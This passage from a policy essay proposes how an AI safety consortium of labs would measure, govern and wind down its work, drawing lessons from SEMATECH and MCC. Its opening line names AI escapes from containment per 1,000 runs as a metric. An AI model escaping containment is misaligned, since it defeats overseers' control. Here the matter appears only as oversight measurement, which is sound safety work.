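- **Containment:** escapes per 1,000 runs, using new tasks that nobody has prepared for.

The consortium should also check whether assessors agree about the severity of incidents. Suppose two assessors rate 100 incidents as serious or minor and agree on 80. If they would have agreed on 50 by chance, Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6, or 60 percent of the possible improvement over chance. If kappa is much lower, the consortium should improve its definitions before comparing labs.

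The consortium could also randomly choose which three labs have their environments tested first and compare them with the other three, but it should never delay an urgent repair for the sake of a comparison.

The first agreement should last three years, less than SEMATECH's five-year first charter or Japan's four-year VLSI project, because AI changes faster than chip making did. Frazier also wants a consortium to close when it has done its job. After two years, independent reviewers should publish what labs have used and what the public has gained. Members could then renew individual programmes, and the government could decide whether to support any that help the public but not the members.

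The founding agreement should also specify who will receive the tests and incident records if the consortium closes. CAISI or the Standards Authority could take over the tests, if either has the staff to maintain them. Incident records are more sensitive, so labs should agree in advance on who may hold them. Otherwise, labs may be reluctant to contribute them.

### Signs of failure

| Warning sign | Earlier case | What to do |
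|---|---|---|
| Labs send junior people or policy staff to do technical work | MCC's members kept their best researchers | Reject them, and reduce the lab's votes until it sends someone suitable |
| Labs praise the tests but release models without using them | MCC's reports sat on shelves | Publish which tests each lab used before each release |
| Projects move towards features that members can sell | MCC's vice presidents wanted quick results | Return the work to individual labs |
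| Members ask for more time before publication, again and again | The carmakers controlled what they published | Let the outside panel publish on schedule |
| Meetings turn to release dates | The smog case | Stop the meeting and call in lawyers |
| Outside money grows while dues fall | MCC in the 1990s and SEMATECH in Albany | Ask members which work they would still pay for |
| One departure would close a programme | Natcast depended on one department | Find more contributors or make the programme smaller |

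A fall in the labs' own safety spending is harder to interpret, as the fall in members' own research spending was at SEMATECH. An AI consortium should therefore ask each lab which safety projects it has ended since joining, and why. The consortium is working if a lab stopped writing a biology test because the shared one was better, but a lab that closed a project nobody else has taken up may be using the consortium as an excuse to do less.
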